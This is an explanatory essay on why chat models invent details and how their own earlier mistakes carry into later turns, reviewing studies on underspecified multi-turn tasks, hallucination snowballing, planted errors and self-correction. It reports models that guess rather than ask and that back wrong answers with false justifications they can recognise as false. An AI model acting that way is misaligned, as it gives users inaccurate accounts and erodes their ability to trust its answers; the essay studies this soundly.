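Psychologists also call these inventions confabulation, a term from the study of brain damage. In 1987, the psychiatrist Michael Kopelman distinguished two kinds. Provoked confabulation is a false answer given when someone is asked for more than they can remember, and healthy people do it too when a memory is weak. Spontaneous confabulation occurs unprompted, and Kopelman linked it to damage to the frontal lobes. In *True and False Memories in Children and Adults* (1995), Schacter, Kagan and Leichtman compared young children with adults who had frontal-lobe damage, discussing confabulation and forgetting where information came from in both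 groups. The comparison might help explain why Ackil and Zaragoza's youngest participants did worst, though young children differ from college students in many other ways.

Forced fabrication produces provoked inventions, and the depreciation schedule is a close equivalent. Chat models also add details that nobody asked for, such as the angry voters in Llama's answer to Lachenmaier and colleagues. Better questions can prevent some of the provoked inventions, but users have less control over the unrequested ones.

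### Tasks revealed one piece at a time

A model may also invent details when the user has said nothing false but hasn't finished explaining. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) studied this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. One instruction was a school maths problem that asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he can build 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user's first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give the building rate, the target and the melting rate.

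GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. It had the whole instruction and revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation, so a model that asked how fast Jay works would probably get the answer. The researchers did not tell the tested model that the instruction would come in pieces. Software checked each complete answer, and the conversation continued until an answer was right or no pieces remained.

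The researchers prepared about 600 instructions for six tasks: writing Python functions, database queries and commands for other software, solving maths problems, describing tables and summarising documents. They ran each instruction ten times on each of 15 models from eight families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Across the models, the average score was 39% lower with the split instructions than with the complete ones. GPT-4.1 fell from 91.7 to 70.7 out of 100 on maths and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries.

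Models kept 95.1% of their original performance on average when the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, so splitting had not garbled the instructions. The number of turns was not enough to cause the fall either, since two models' scores did not drop when they translated a German document that arrived two sentences at a time. Each German sentence can mostly be translated on its own, but nobody can work out when Jay will be ready without knowing about the melting.

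The models also became more erratic, which average scores don't show. Laban and colleagues took the ten scores for each instruction and defined aptitude as the 90th percentile, roughly how well the model does on a good run. Unreliability was the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles, or between a good run and a bad one. With split instructions, aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points. Most models could still solve most of the problems on a good run, so the result depended heavily on what happened during the conversation.

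### Early and late answers

Laban and colleagues grouped the code and maths conversations by when the model first tried to give a complete answer. The average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation. It rose to 40.5, 51.7 and 60.4 in the next three fifths, and to 64.4 in the last. In the other four tasks, models usually attempted an answer on the first turn, which left too few late attempts to compare.

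The researchers think that early answers contain wrong assumptions, which then conflict with what the user says later. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it. The researchers didn't control when the models answered, so the early and late groups may have contained different problems. The stopping rule may also have distorted the figures. A conversation ended as soon as an answer was correct. If the researchers counted only the turns that took place, a correct first attempt was always in the last fifth of the conversation, even if it was a lucky guess on the second turn.

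Another of their tests is more convincing. After a split conversation had failed, the user told the model that its earlier answers were wrong, repeated every piece of information in one list and asked it to try again. Over four tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 90.9 when it got such a list at the start of a new conversation. In both cases it had all the information in one message, so the 14-point difference must come from the earlier conversation, which includes the model's own wrong answers. How a model reuses those answers is a separate question from why it gives them so early.

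All 15 models are old by now. The dated versions run from March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) to April 2025 (o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had tested newer models on the same six tasks. The loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python. That improvement is modest given how much better the newer models were at the tasks themselves, though later models may well do better.

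### Why a model guesses instead of asking

A model that has too little information can ask a question or say that it doesn't know, but it often guesses, partly because of how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by saying it doesn't know. Adam Kalai and three colleagues made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), and found that most of the popular tests they examined gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers who use these scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to keep the version that guesses.

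When wrong answers are penalized, guessing no longer always raises the expected score. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points, and the chance of being right is p, a guess is worth p − (1 − p)c points on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of one point, guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 50%, and with a penalty of three points, only if it is above 75%.

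In the conference version of their study, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explained that they scored each conversation by its best answer. Scores fell even though a wrong guess on the second turn did not directly lower them and a lucky guess received full credit.

Tests also usually state the whole problem in one message, so a model gains nothing by asking a question. Laban and colleagues cite research on conversation logs that found humans were 15 times more likely than models to ask follow-up questions. People who rate replies during training may make models even less likely to ask if they prefer a full answer over a short question, as they might when they see only one turn.

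In the conference version of the study, warning the model that the conversation would probably have several turns and leave things out produced an average gain of only about 1%. This suggests that models don't guess only because they expect complete instructions. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), which describes an entry in a competition for answering questions from documents, reports that underspecified questions were the hardest category for every model it tested. The people who built that test had noticed that models tend to settle on one plausible reading of a vague question, even when the prompt tells them to ask for clarification.

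Further training helps much more. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to wait for the whole task before answering. Its accuracy on tasks split across several messages rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. The training also targeted the final answer, so waiting may not account for the whole gain. But the only guide to correct answers was the model's own behavior when it received a task in one message, so most of the accuracy it had lost on split tasks was due to a habit that training could change.

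Preventing a model from answering too early has had mixed results. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) gave models logic problems with three facts missing and rejected any answer given before the model had asked three questions. The share of problems on which the model gathered enough information rose by 25.7 percentage points for the larger of two Qwen models and by 9.7 points for the smaller. For GPT-5-mini it rose from 85.8% to 88.7%, which could be chance. GPT-5-mini was already asking for what it needed most of the time, so the rule had less to correct.

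Asking more questions doesn't always help. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) told a model that writes database queries to ask ten questions before submitting its answer. This recovered much of what the model lost by stopping too early, but on average only 4.8 of the questions concerned a real ambiguity, while 2.9 were about unimportant matters and 1.8 were ones the user couldn't answer. Even a model that asks good questions may use the replies badly. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) trained two small models on questions about finance and found that they quickly got better at deciding whether to ask, but still struggled to answer correctly once they had the missing information.

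It can also be hard to say when a model is guessing. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) labeled each turn of several hundred split conversations according to whether the user had yet said enough. Eight people checked the labels and repeatedly found details wrongly counted as missing, because they only confirmed what a sensible reader would have assumed. A model that assumes the ordinary case without asking saves the user time, and a test that counts this as a failure makes models look worse than they are.

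### Two reasons to guess

A witness in a forced fabrication experiment guesses under social pressure. The interviewer has authority, repeats the request and won't move on without an answer. When Johannsdottir and colleagues didn't force students to answer, they left more than half of the false questions about the party scene unanswered. The simulated user in Laban's study applied no such pressure and was ready to supply the missing facts, yet in four of the six tasks models usually attempted an answer immediately.

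Chat software produces a reply to every message, so something has to follow "How long before Jay's ready?" The reply could just as well be "How many snowballs does he need?" The tendency to give a number instead comes from training and scoring, long before the conversation begins. It is more like the habit of a student who has sat many exams with no penalty for wrong answers than the position of a witness in an interview room.

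The two sets of experiments also use different kinds of gap. Any answer that describes the boy's bleeding is wrong, because he did not bleed. Jay's problem does have an answer, and a model that guesses the missing numbers may occasionally be right. The auditor's objection, like the boy's bleeding, never happened. A model trained only to wait for more information could still get it wrong by asking the user which objection they mean, which sounds careful but accepts that there was one.

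Witnesses start out knowing that they guessed, and in Chrobak and Zaragoza's experiment most of them still knew a week later. A model can lose that information by the next turn if its reply states the guess without a caveat and the software omits the reasoning behind the guess from the conversation history.

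## How an earlier answer becomes a premise for later ones

In the auditor example, the user's request for a letter at turn 4 no longer pushes the model to guess. The letter is still wrong because, before writing it, the model reads its own first answer, which gives the depreciation schedule as the cause.

### A reply as a draw

Call the user's messages x₁, x₂ and so on, and the model's replies y₁, y₂ and so on. The reply at turn t is a random draw from

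p(yₜ | x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, ..., xₜ)

which gives the probability of each possible reply, given all the text to the right of the bar. The trained model stays the same during the conversation, so any change in these probabilities from one turn to the next comes from that text.

The text the model reads includes its own earlier replies, each of which was sampled from several possible replies. When asked why the second auditor objected, the model might have blamed the valuation of unsold stock or answered that the report names only one auditor. Once an answer is in the transcript, the model reads it at every later turn, and the alternatives have no further influence. If the model had happened to blame the stock valuation, the letter at turn 4 would have defended that valuation, probably just as competently.

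Models learn to keep later replies consistent with earlier ones largely from training, in which they predict how texts continue, and most texts are consistent with themselves. The formula itself doesn't require this consistency. A memo that gives depreciation as the cause on its first page rarely gives a different cause on its third. Users depend on this consistency too, since a request like "make it shorter" means nothing without the reply it refers to. But a guess without a caveat looks like any other statement in the transcript, so it can shift later replies as much as a fact does.

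### An example over 20 turns

Suppose that a model has a 2% chance of making an error at each turn. If the errors are independent, a conversation of 20 turns will contain 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 errors on average. Now suppose that the first error raises the chance to 20% at every later turn. (Both figures are invented.) The chance of reaching turn t without an error is 0.98ᵗ⁻¹, so the chance of an error at turn t is

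0.98ᵗ⁻¹ × 0.02 + (1 − 0.98ᵗ⁻¹) × 0.20

Adding this up over 20 turns gives about 1.0 expected errors, two and a half times as many as before.

The share of conversations with no errors is the same in both cases, about 67%, because the first error can't result from an earlier one. All the extra errors fall in the remaining third, where the average rises from 1.2 errors per conversation to 3.0. Someone who tries the model a few times may therefore see no errors, while another user sees several in one conversation.

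In the example, the error rate across all conversations climbs from 2% at turn 1 to nearly 8% at turn 20. Conversation length itself has no effect, but a researcher who plotted these rates would probably conclude that long conversations make the model worse. Errors can also cluster in some conversations because the subjects are harder, even if no error causes another. To find out whether earlier errors cause later ones, researchers have to change the earlier replies and see what happens to the later ones.

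### Defending a wrong first word

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual name, snowballing, for the way a model's earlier errors lead to later ones. The paper studied this within single replies, where the model also generates each piece of text based on what came before. A model that has already written "No" has to continue with an explanation that fits that answer.

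"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" (Zhang et al., 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without some working. A third asked whether a number was prime, and it always was. Another third asked whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and none had. The rest listed 12 flights and asked whether they connected two cities, which they never did. Both models began with yes or no more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 39.9% of the questions and GPT-4 on only 16.6%, and they justified their wrong answers with false details. GPT-4, for example, answered that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685.

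The researchers then asked the same model about each false detail in a new conversation, such as whether 13 divides 9,677. ChatGPT recognized 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognized 87%. Missing knowledge therefore doesn't explain most of these claims. The models seem to have made them because they had already given an answer that needed support. The test may slightly overstate how well the models recognize false claims, because it included no true ones, and a model that tended to reject any claim it was asked to check would also have scored well.

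The models made far fewer mistakes when prompted to think step by step. They got every senator question right, and their error rates fell to 10% or less on the primes and 30% or less on the flights. But a wrong step in the working had the same effect as a wrong first word. In about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still got a question wrong, its working contained a false claim that it could recognize as false when asked about it separately.

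Both models are long obsolete, and current ones usually reason before answering. In a conversation, though, each finished reply still commits the model in the same way, however much reasoning came before it.

### The running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether mistakes in earlier replies cause new ones, using a task that needs no outside knowledge or planning. Each model gets a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn the user sends one word, and the model must look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with only the new total. If the user sends "alarm" (88) and then "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

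The researchers began with seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3 32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Self-conditioning, the rise in a model's error rate when its transcript already contains its own errors, can't explain these first mistakes because there were no earlier errors in the transcript.

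Accuracy on individual turns is better evidence, and it also fell as the conversations continued. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The falling accuracy therefore meant that the models were making new mistakes more often.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models become less accurate over a long conversation only because the transcript gets longer. They replaced the models' earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier replies were right, the models still did worse than at turn 1, which is an effect of length. As the share of wrong replies rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. Only the errors had changed, not the length of the transcript, so the errors must have caused the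 additional fall.

Larger models were better at handling long histories but no better at handling errors in them. For example, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, each with more than 600 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but got worse as the researchers added errors. This may be a side effect of a useful ability, stronger in larger models, to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. A history full of wrong totals is also a set of examples, and a model that follows them will produce more wrong totals.

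Qwen3 models did much better with thinking switched on, keeping the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. These models' training rewarded correct final answers, which may have weakened the habit of continuing whatever pattern the text contains. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, leaving less text to influence the model. The researchers read the reasoning at later turns and found no references to the earlier answers.

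Ordinary Gemma 3 models still did worse as errors accumulated, even when they were told to work step by step and wrote out their working. The researchers had to keep this working in the transcript. When they removed it, the models stopped writing any, although the prompt still asked for it. The models were copying the form of their earlier replies as well as the mistakes.

This experiment measures something slightly different from what happens to the auditor. The depreciation schedule is like a wrong total that the model carries forward, which the scoring ignores. A letter that defends the schedule well would therefore count as a correct turn, since it follows properly from the previous answer. The running total also shows that a model that has already made errors may make new ones more often. It can't show whether a false statement about an auditor would make a model more careless about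 other things, such as dates.

Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more realistic work by reading notes on AI agents' failed runs. They judged that something like self-conditioning had occurred in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. These estimates are loose, since the researchers searched for notes about repeated mistakes, and an agent may repeat a mistake because the same obstacle is still there.

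### Errors carried over in real chats

Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for the harmful influence of a model's earlier replies in ordinary conversations. Of 729 GPT-5.2 replies, 104 were flagged for it. The largest group of these showed "intent override", in which the model follows an earlier reply instead of the user's latest message. In one of their examples, a small Qwen model had written a tutorial on Python functions. The user then wrote "Reflect on your response", and the model wrote the tutorial again.

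Another 30 replies reused code that was wrong or in the wrong programming language, six continued a rambling style of reasoning, and one misapplied an earlier formula. The flagged replies made up 14% of all replies but came from 59 of the 150 conversations (39%). A user is more likely to notice the share of conversations affected.

In one example of a repeated false fact, a Qwen model writing about novels with child narrators included *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, which both have adult narrators. When the user later asked for an abstract and supplied a text that mentioned neither book, the model listed both again.

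In another case, a user revealed a maths problem piece by piece. John has an 80-foot tree, can use 80% of it, cuts that part into 4-foot logs, makes five planks from each log and sells each plank for $1.20. When given the height, a small Qwen model assumed that the tree was a cylinder 10 inches across and calculated a volume of 44.2 cubic feet. It used this figure to get a usable volume of 35.4 cubic feet, then 16.3 logs, 81.5 planks and $97.80. The right answer is $96, which the same model gave when the transcript left out its earlier replies.

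Huang and colleagues blame the invented diameter, but any diameter would have given the right answer with exact arithmetic, because it cancels out when the model divides the tree's volume by the volume of a log. The extra money comes mostly from an arithmetic error in the volume, which should have been about 43.6 cubic feet. The invented diameter contributed indirectly, by leading the model into an unnecessary calculation whose error carried through four more turns. The final answer is less than 2% too high, so a user would have little reason to question it.

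GPT-5.2 was reasoning at a medium setting when it wrote the 729 replies, so thinking does not remove the problem in ordinary chats, although it seemed to in the running total. The task may explain the difference. In the running total, the numbers and the user's words contain everything the model needs, so it can reach the right answer without relying on its earlier replies. In the chats, about 64% of the user's later messages followed up on something earlier, and a model often has to read its old replies to understand what the user wants.

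The count depends on which replies Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged, and the model's average confidence in the three main categories was only about 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Repeating the same mistake

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, measured what happens when a transcript contains the same wrong answer several times. They wrote an exchange themselves in which the user asks the model to solve a problem and the assistant gives a wrong answer, and included it in the transcript one to ten times. The user never objects, and after the last wrong answer asks once more. The researchers call the result pigeonholing because the earlier text confines the model to one or a few answers.

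Researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 43 problems about shapes and on programming problems. Wrong answers in the assistant's earlier replies lowered accuracy on the shape problems by 37% on average. In programming, five earlier mistakes lowered accuracy by 36%. Each model's programming set was 50 problems it had failed on its first attempt, so the 36% figure describes problems the model already found difficult.

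In one experiment on how the number of earlier mistakes affects accuracy, three small models took multiple-choice tests in six areas, including science, general reasoning and social situations. One earlier mistake lowered a model's average accuracy by 10–42%, depending on the model, and five lowered it by 24–62%. Accuracy fell almost steadily as the number of mistakes rose from one to five.

The models could have done worse simply because the exchange confused them, in which case their wrong answers should have been spread over all the wrong options. The researchers checked this on 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. They had picked the planted mistake at random from the three wrong options, so if it had no influence, about a third of a model's wrong answers would match it. The table gives the percentage that did match.

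| Model | 2 earlier mistakes | 5 earlier mistakes | 10 earlier mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.4 | 93.7 | 98.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.9 | 90.0 | 99.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58.4 | 65.2 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1 | 82.7 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.5 | 79.8 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3 | 71.7 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86.5 | 90.5 | 93.8 |

Every figure is well above a third, and every model copied more as the mistakes accumulated. The models' answers also became less varied. The researchers asked each model 50 of the questions, 50 times each. After ten copies of an answer, Gemma 2 9B answered each question the same way all 50 times. Someone who repeated a question to check the model's certainty would have found its answers completely consistent.

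Correct and harmless replies have the same effect. When the transcript contained five copies of a working solution to a programming problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same solution in all 50 attempts at three of the five problems. It had written between 3 and 27 different ones before the copies were added. Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked whether people would buy a pill that flattens the stomach in three days, had worded its answer differently every time. After five copies of one answer, it gave that answer word for word in 44 of 50 attempts. The models seem to repeat what is in the transcript whether or not it is true.

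The script encourages copying more than an ordinary conversation would. A person who asks the same thing six times normally shows some impatience or says what was wrong with the last answer. In the script, the same question gets the same answer over and over, so a system trained to continue text is likely to produce another copy. A single earlier mistake is a more natural situation than five or ten, and it already had a considerable effect on the small models.

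### A false premise over several turns

The experiment closest to the auditor conversation follows one false presupposition from turn to turn. *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests 11 models that can read images on 2,000 of its 4,992 six-turn conversations about photographs. The user asks about something easy to see at turn 1 and about a finer detail, such as a colour or position, at turn 2. The question at turn 3 presupposes something that is not in the picture, for example by asking why a dog is running when there is no dog. The user refers to the dog as "it" at turn 4, asks the model to draw a conclusion from it at turn 5, and tells the model to look closely at the image again at turn 6.

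The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each turn for six of the models. At turn 3, a correct answer has to reject the false premise.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 61.4 | 31.6 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 60.0 | 33.3 | 57.0 | 26.7 | 9.4 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 | 35.0 | 51.0 | 24.3 | 10.6 | 74.4 |
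| GPT-5 | 68.0 | 39.0 | 46.7 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 77.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1 | 37.5 | 61.3 | 59.5 | 65.2 | 76.4 |
| Seed-1.6 | 65.6 | 37.8 | 69.3 | 64.0 | 62.6 | 78.3 |

LLaVA, a small, older model, accepted nearly every false premise and did not recover until the user told it to look again. Kimi K2.5 and Seed-1.6 held steady from turn 3 to turn 5, but Seed-1.6 answered all three turns correctly in only 41.7% of conversations, and GPT-5 in 23.3%.

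Jiang and colleagues attribute the fall after turn 3 to snowballing, in which the model builds on its earlier errors, but their figures suggest that this is only part of the cause. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the premise at turn 3 in 51.0% of the conversations but answered correctly at turn 5 in only 10.6%. It was therefore wrong at turn 5 in at least 79% of the conversations where it had rejected the premise at turn 3. In those conversations, it had no acceptance at turn 3 to build on. A more likely cause is the user's questions at turns 4 and 5, which again presuppose the missing object. The test therefore combines repeated suggestion with self-generated contamination, and its figures don't show how much each contributes.

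The turns also differ in difficulty, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the comparison between turns. Accuracy fell by almost half between turns 1 and 2, probably in large part because finer details are harder to see. Most models did better at turn 6 than at turn 1. GPT-5 graded all the answers, including its own, but its grades agreed closely with those of three human experts.

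When the researchers left out turn 1 or turn 2, so that the false premise came earlier, accuracy also fell earlier. The drop therefore depended more on the false premise than on the length of the conversation. The recovery at turn 6 suggests that the models could still use the image but had relied more on the false text. Similarly, GPT-4o could often state a German party's real position when the question did not presuppose the opposite.

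### Content, length and authorship

Longer conversations contain more errors to build on, so tests of length can easily end up measuring the effect of content instead. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, tried to separate the two effects. They asked three small models 999 yes-or-no questions, either directly or at the end of conversations of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. The earlier turns contained procedural remarks, related subject matter, vague references to things that don't exist, or similar vague material that also pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

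Longer conversations mostly made no difference or improved the answers. The exception was Qwen2.5 7B with misleading material. As those conversations grew longer, its accuracy fell and it answered "I don't know" less often, while the other two models gave that answer more often. Since the longer misleading conversations also contained more misleading turns, Qwen's decline could come from repetition as much as from length. But the results count against the view that long conversations are harmful in themselves.

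The filler test by Huang and colleagues, in which none of the 96 flagged problems came back, supports the same conclusion only weakly. The judge checked for harm carried over from earlier replies, but the filler was mostly Wikipedia passages and left almost nothing to carry over, so a result at or near zero was likely.

The test also can't show that the model gives its own words special weight, because the filler removed the false facts too. GPT-5.2's apology for the "garbage text" led Huang and colleagues to suggest that models may treat their past replies as privileged. But the apology shows only that the model accepted the text as its own, and the model did not use that text in its answer. To test whether authorship matters, a researcher has to keep the false sentence and change only who appears to have said it, such as by moving it from the assistant's message to the user's. Nam and colleagues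 did something close to this with opinions on controversial claims. The models switched sides more often when the opposing view appeared as their own (28% of replies) than when it appeared as the user's (18%).

Deliberate attackers exploit the same tendency of models to stay consistent with what a conversation already contains.

### Planted and natural mistakes

The experiments with planted mistakes show cause and effect most clearly, but those mistakes differ from the ones a model makes naturally. The wrong options in the science questions were random, and the wrong totals were given without any working. A model's natural mistakes are answers to which it assigns high probability, and they usually come with a plausible explanation. They may therefore be harder for the model to abandon, and Nam and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger with such mistakes.

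Planting can also exaggerate the problem, because it puts mistakes into questions that the model would normally answer correctly, where natural mistakes are rare. Nam and colleagues found only a weak link between how well a model first did on a question and how well it did after seeing wrong answers to it, so easy questions offered little protection. This is worrying if a mistake does occur, but the size of the drop in performance doesn't show how often a user should expect mistakes. The 20% in the 20-turn example likewise applies only after a first error.

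In natural conversations, it is hard to tell whether one failure caused the next, because a model that fails twice on the same subject may have found the subject hard both times. The best evidence comes from studies that let models make their own mistakes and then remove them. One example is the 14-point gap that Laban and colleagues found between a failed conversation and a new one. Huang and colleagues took 103 maths problems from the same study and revealed them piece by piece. When they replaced the models' earlier replies with a short placeholder but kept all of the user's messages, the models regained part of their lost accuracy. The models did worse on some problems, since removing a reply can also remove correct working that the model then has to redo.

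## Why a model's own words are hard to doubt and hard to withdraw

A guess in the transcript does harm only while the model relies on it. The model could recognize it as a guess, or drop it when the user points out the mistake. Both are difficult for people with their own memories, and difficult for models too, though partly for different reasons.

### How people trace a detail to its source

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the source monitoring account, in which a memory has no label giving its source, so people have to judge the source from the memory's qualities. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and concludes that it was on the radio. Memories of real events usually contain more sights, sounds and details of time and place than memories of imagined ones.

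This is only true on average, so people make mistakes. Someone who imagines a scene vividly may later remember it as something they saw. An encyclopedia entry also called *Source Monitoring* gives everyday examples, such as forgetting whether you took your medication or only thought about taking it. More seriously, a witness may remember seeing a defendant at the crime scene with a knife after only hearing about the knife.

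A chat model has more information in one respect, because the transcript marks which messages are its own, although it doesn't mark which sentences in them were guesses. The model can also check a sentence against a document in the transcript, as a person might check a memory against a diary.

Without such a check, a model's own guess is unlikely to stand out as odd, because it is made of words the model rated as likely. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave five open models the same 20 prompts and had each model read all the answers. Every model predicted the next word with more confidence when reading its own answer than when reading another model's. Llama 3.1 70B did not show this difference before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The experiment measured confidence about the next word, not confidence that a statement is true. All five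 models are also much less capable than current ones.

### Why repeating a guess adds no evidence

Suppose the model in the auditor example starts by giving a 30% chance that the dispute was over depreciation. (This grants, for the moment, that there was a dispute.) The odds are then 3 to 7. Now suppose that someone who attended the meeting says it was about depreciation, and that this person would be four times as likely to say so if it was true as if it was false. That figure of 4 is called the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds:

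3/7 × 4 = 12/7

Odds of 12 to 7 are a probability of 12/19, or 63%. If a second, equally reliable person who attended says the same thing independently, the odds become 48 to 7, or 87%.

The model's own guess should not move the odds at all. Call the claim H, the text the model had read T, and its answer y. The model drew y from probabilities that depended only on T, so the truth of the claim had no further influence on the answer. Therefore

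P(H | T, y) = P(H | T) = 30%

The likelihood ratio is 1, and it stays at 1 when the model repeats the claim in the letter and again in the summary. If the model wrongly treats its first answer as testimony from someone who attended the meeting, the probability it assigns to the claim will reach 63%. If it also counts the letter as a second witness, that probability will reach 87%, though the model has learned nothing about the dispute. These numbers are invented to illustrate how quickly the mistake would grow, and nobody has shown that models do this calculation.

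A user is in a different position because the model may know things that the user doesn't. The model's first answer can therefore give the user some evidence, but repeating it adds no more.

Some of the model's earlier replies are evidence for the model too. If it had searched the company's files and found a letter from the auditor, its reply would have depended on the letter's contents. Likewise, a model that has properly multiplied 13 by 745 has a new result, which it can sensibly use later instead of repeating the multiplication. If models ignored everything they had written, they would lose such results.

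### Whose answer it was

A model might also give an earlier answer extra weight simply because the answer appears to be its own. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested this with 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm. Eight models placed their answers on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers then presented each dilemma again with a note that named a position the model had not preferred and described it as the previous answer of the model, the user or another AI. They counted the model as adopting that position if it now gave the position a higher probability than its original first choice.

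The table shows how often three older models did so, as a percentage of trials.

| Model | The model's own answer | The user's answer | Another AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91 | 44 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80 | 61 | 49 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 61 |

The other five models, which Wang and Koch group as newer, were much less likely to adopt a position that a note presented as their own earlier answer. They did so in 12% (GPT-5.4) to 42% (Qwen-3.7-Max) of trials, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 19%. All five still adopted a position more often when it was attributed to them than when it was attributed to another AI, but the gap was only 5 to 27 percentage points.

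For some models, much of the effect depended on the word "your". On a sample of 20 dilemmas, GPT-4o adopted the position 80.6% of the time after a note that began "Note that your previous answer was", but only 13.3% of the time when the researchers left out "your". GPT-5.4 responded about equally to every version of the note.

Wang and Koch also tested whether a model would give up the planted position after adopting it. They presented the dilemma again, repeated the note, and added an argument for the model's original choice. Most models still favored the planted position in 26–47% of cases, and Qwen-2.5 did in 86%. The paper compares this to human commitment, in which people defend a position because they have already taken it. But it describes the follow-up as an independent request, so the model presumably could not see that it had adopted the position. A simpler explanation is that the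 researchers followed up only on cases where the note had worked, and then showed the model the same note again. That would also explain why it made little difference at this stage whom the note credited with the answer.

The results are limited evidence about contamination because moral dilemmas have no agreed right answer. A model that sticks to what it supposedly said before isn't getting a fact wrong, and consistency is a reasonable way to settle a close call. Wang and Koch also used 17 factual questions, but only to test whether models resist positions further from their own, without varying who had supposedly given the answer. The notes also only stated what the model had supposedly said, whereas the depreciation schedule is in one of the model's actual replies, with an explanation.

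### Correcting the user but not itself

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, changed where the wrong statement appeared. In one version of an example, the user asked for 1 + 1 and added that the answer is 3, and the model explained that it is 2. In the other version, Tsui wrote "The answer is 3" into the model's own reply and let the model continue. The model ended its turn without correcting it.

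Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

If a model reached the right answer after 80% of the user's errors but 20% of its own, its blind spot would be 1 − 20/80, or 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without thinking, on problems ranging from trivial sums to long mathematical solutions. Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. Missing knowledge can't explain this gap, because a model that corrects an error in the user's message must know enough to correct it.

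Tsui's explanation is that the models had seen few examples of a writer correcting itself, because people who write or choose model answers prefer ones without mistakes. In five collections of ordinary training conversations, the typical answer contained no words that usually introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two collections of reasoning written by thinking models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other.

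Two experiments support this. In the first, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 pieces of reasoning that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. The model became better at correcting errors in maths, although very little of the training material was mathematical. The second involved no training. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. With thinking off, Qwen3 14B reached the right answer in 11.7% of cases after an error in its own reply, and in 86.8% when Tsui added "Wait", slightly more than with thinking on. Thinking models generally had little or no blind spot.

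The experiment only partly matches the auditor conversation. The model got a new turn to respond to the user's error, but its own error was in a reply it was still writing. Tsui acknowledges that the design therefore can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of getting a new turn. At turn 4 of the auditor conversation, the model is starting a new reply, so it may find its old answer easier to question than an error in a reply it is still writing. The result applies most directly to the models that Zhang and colleagues studied, which had to continue from a wrong "No".

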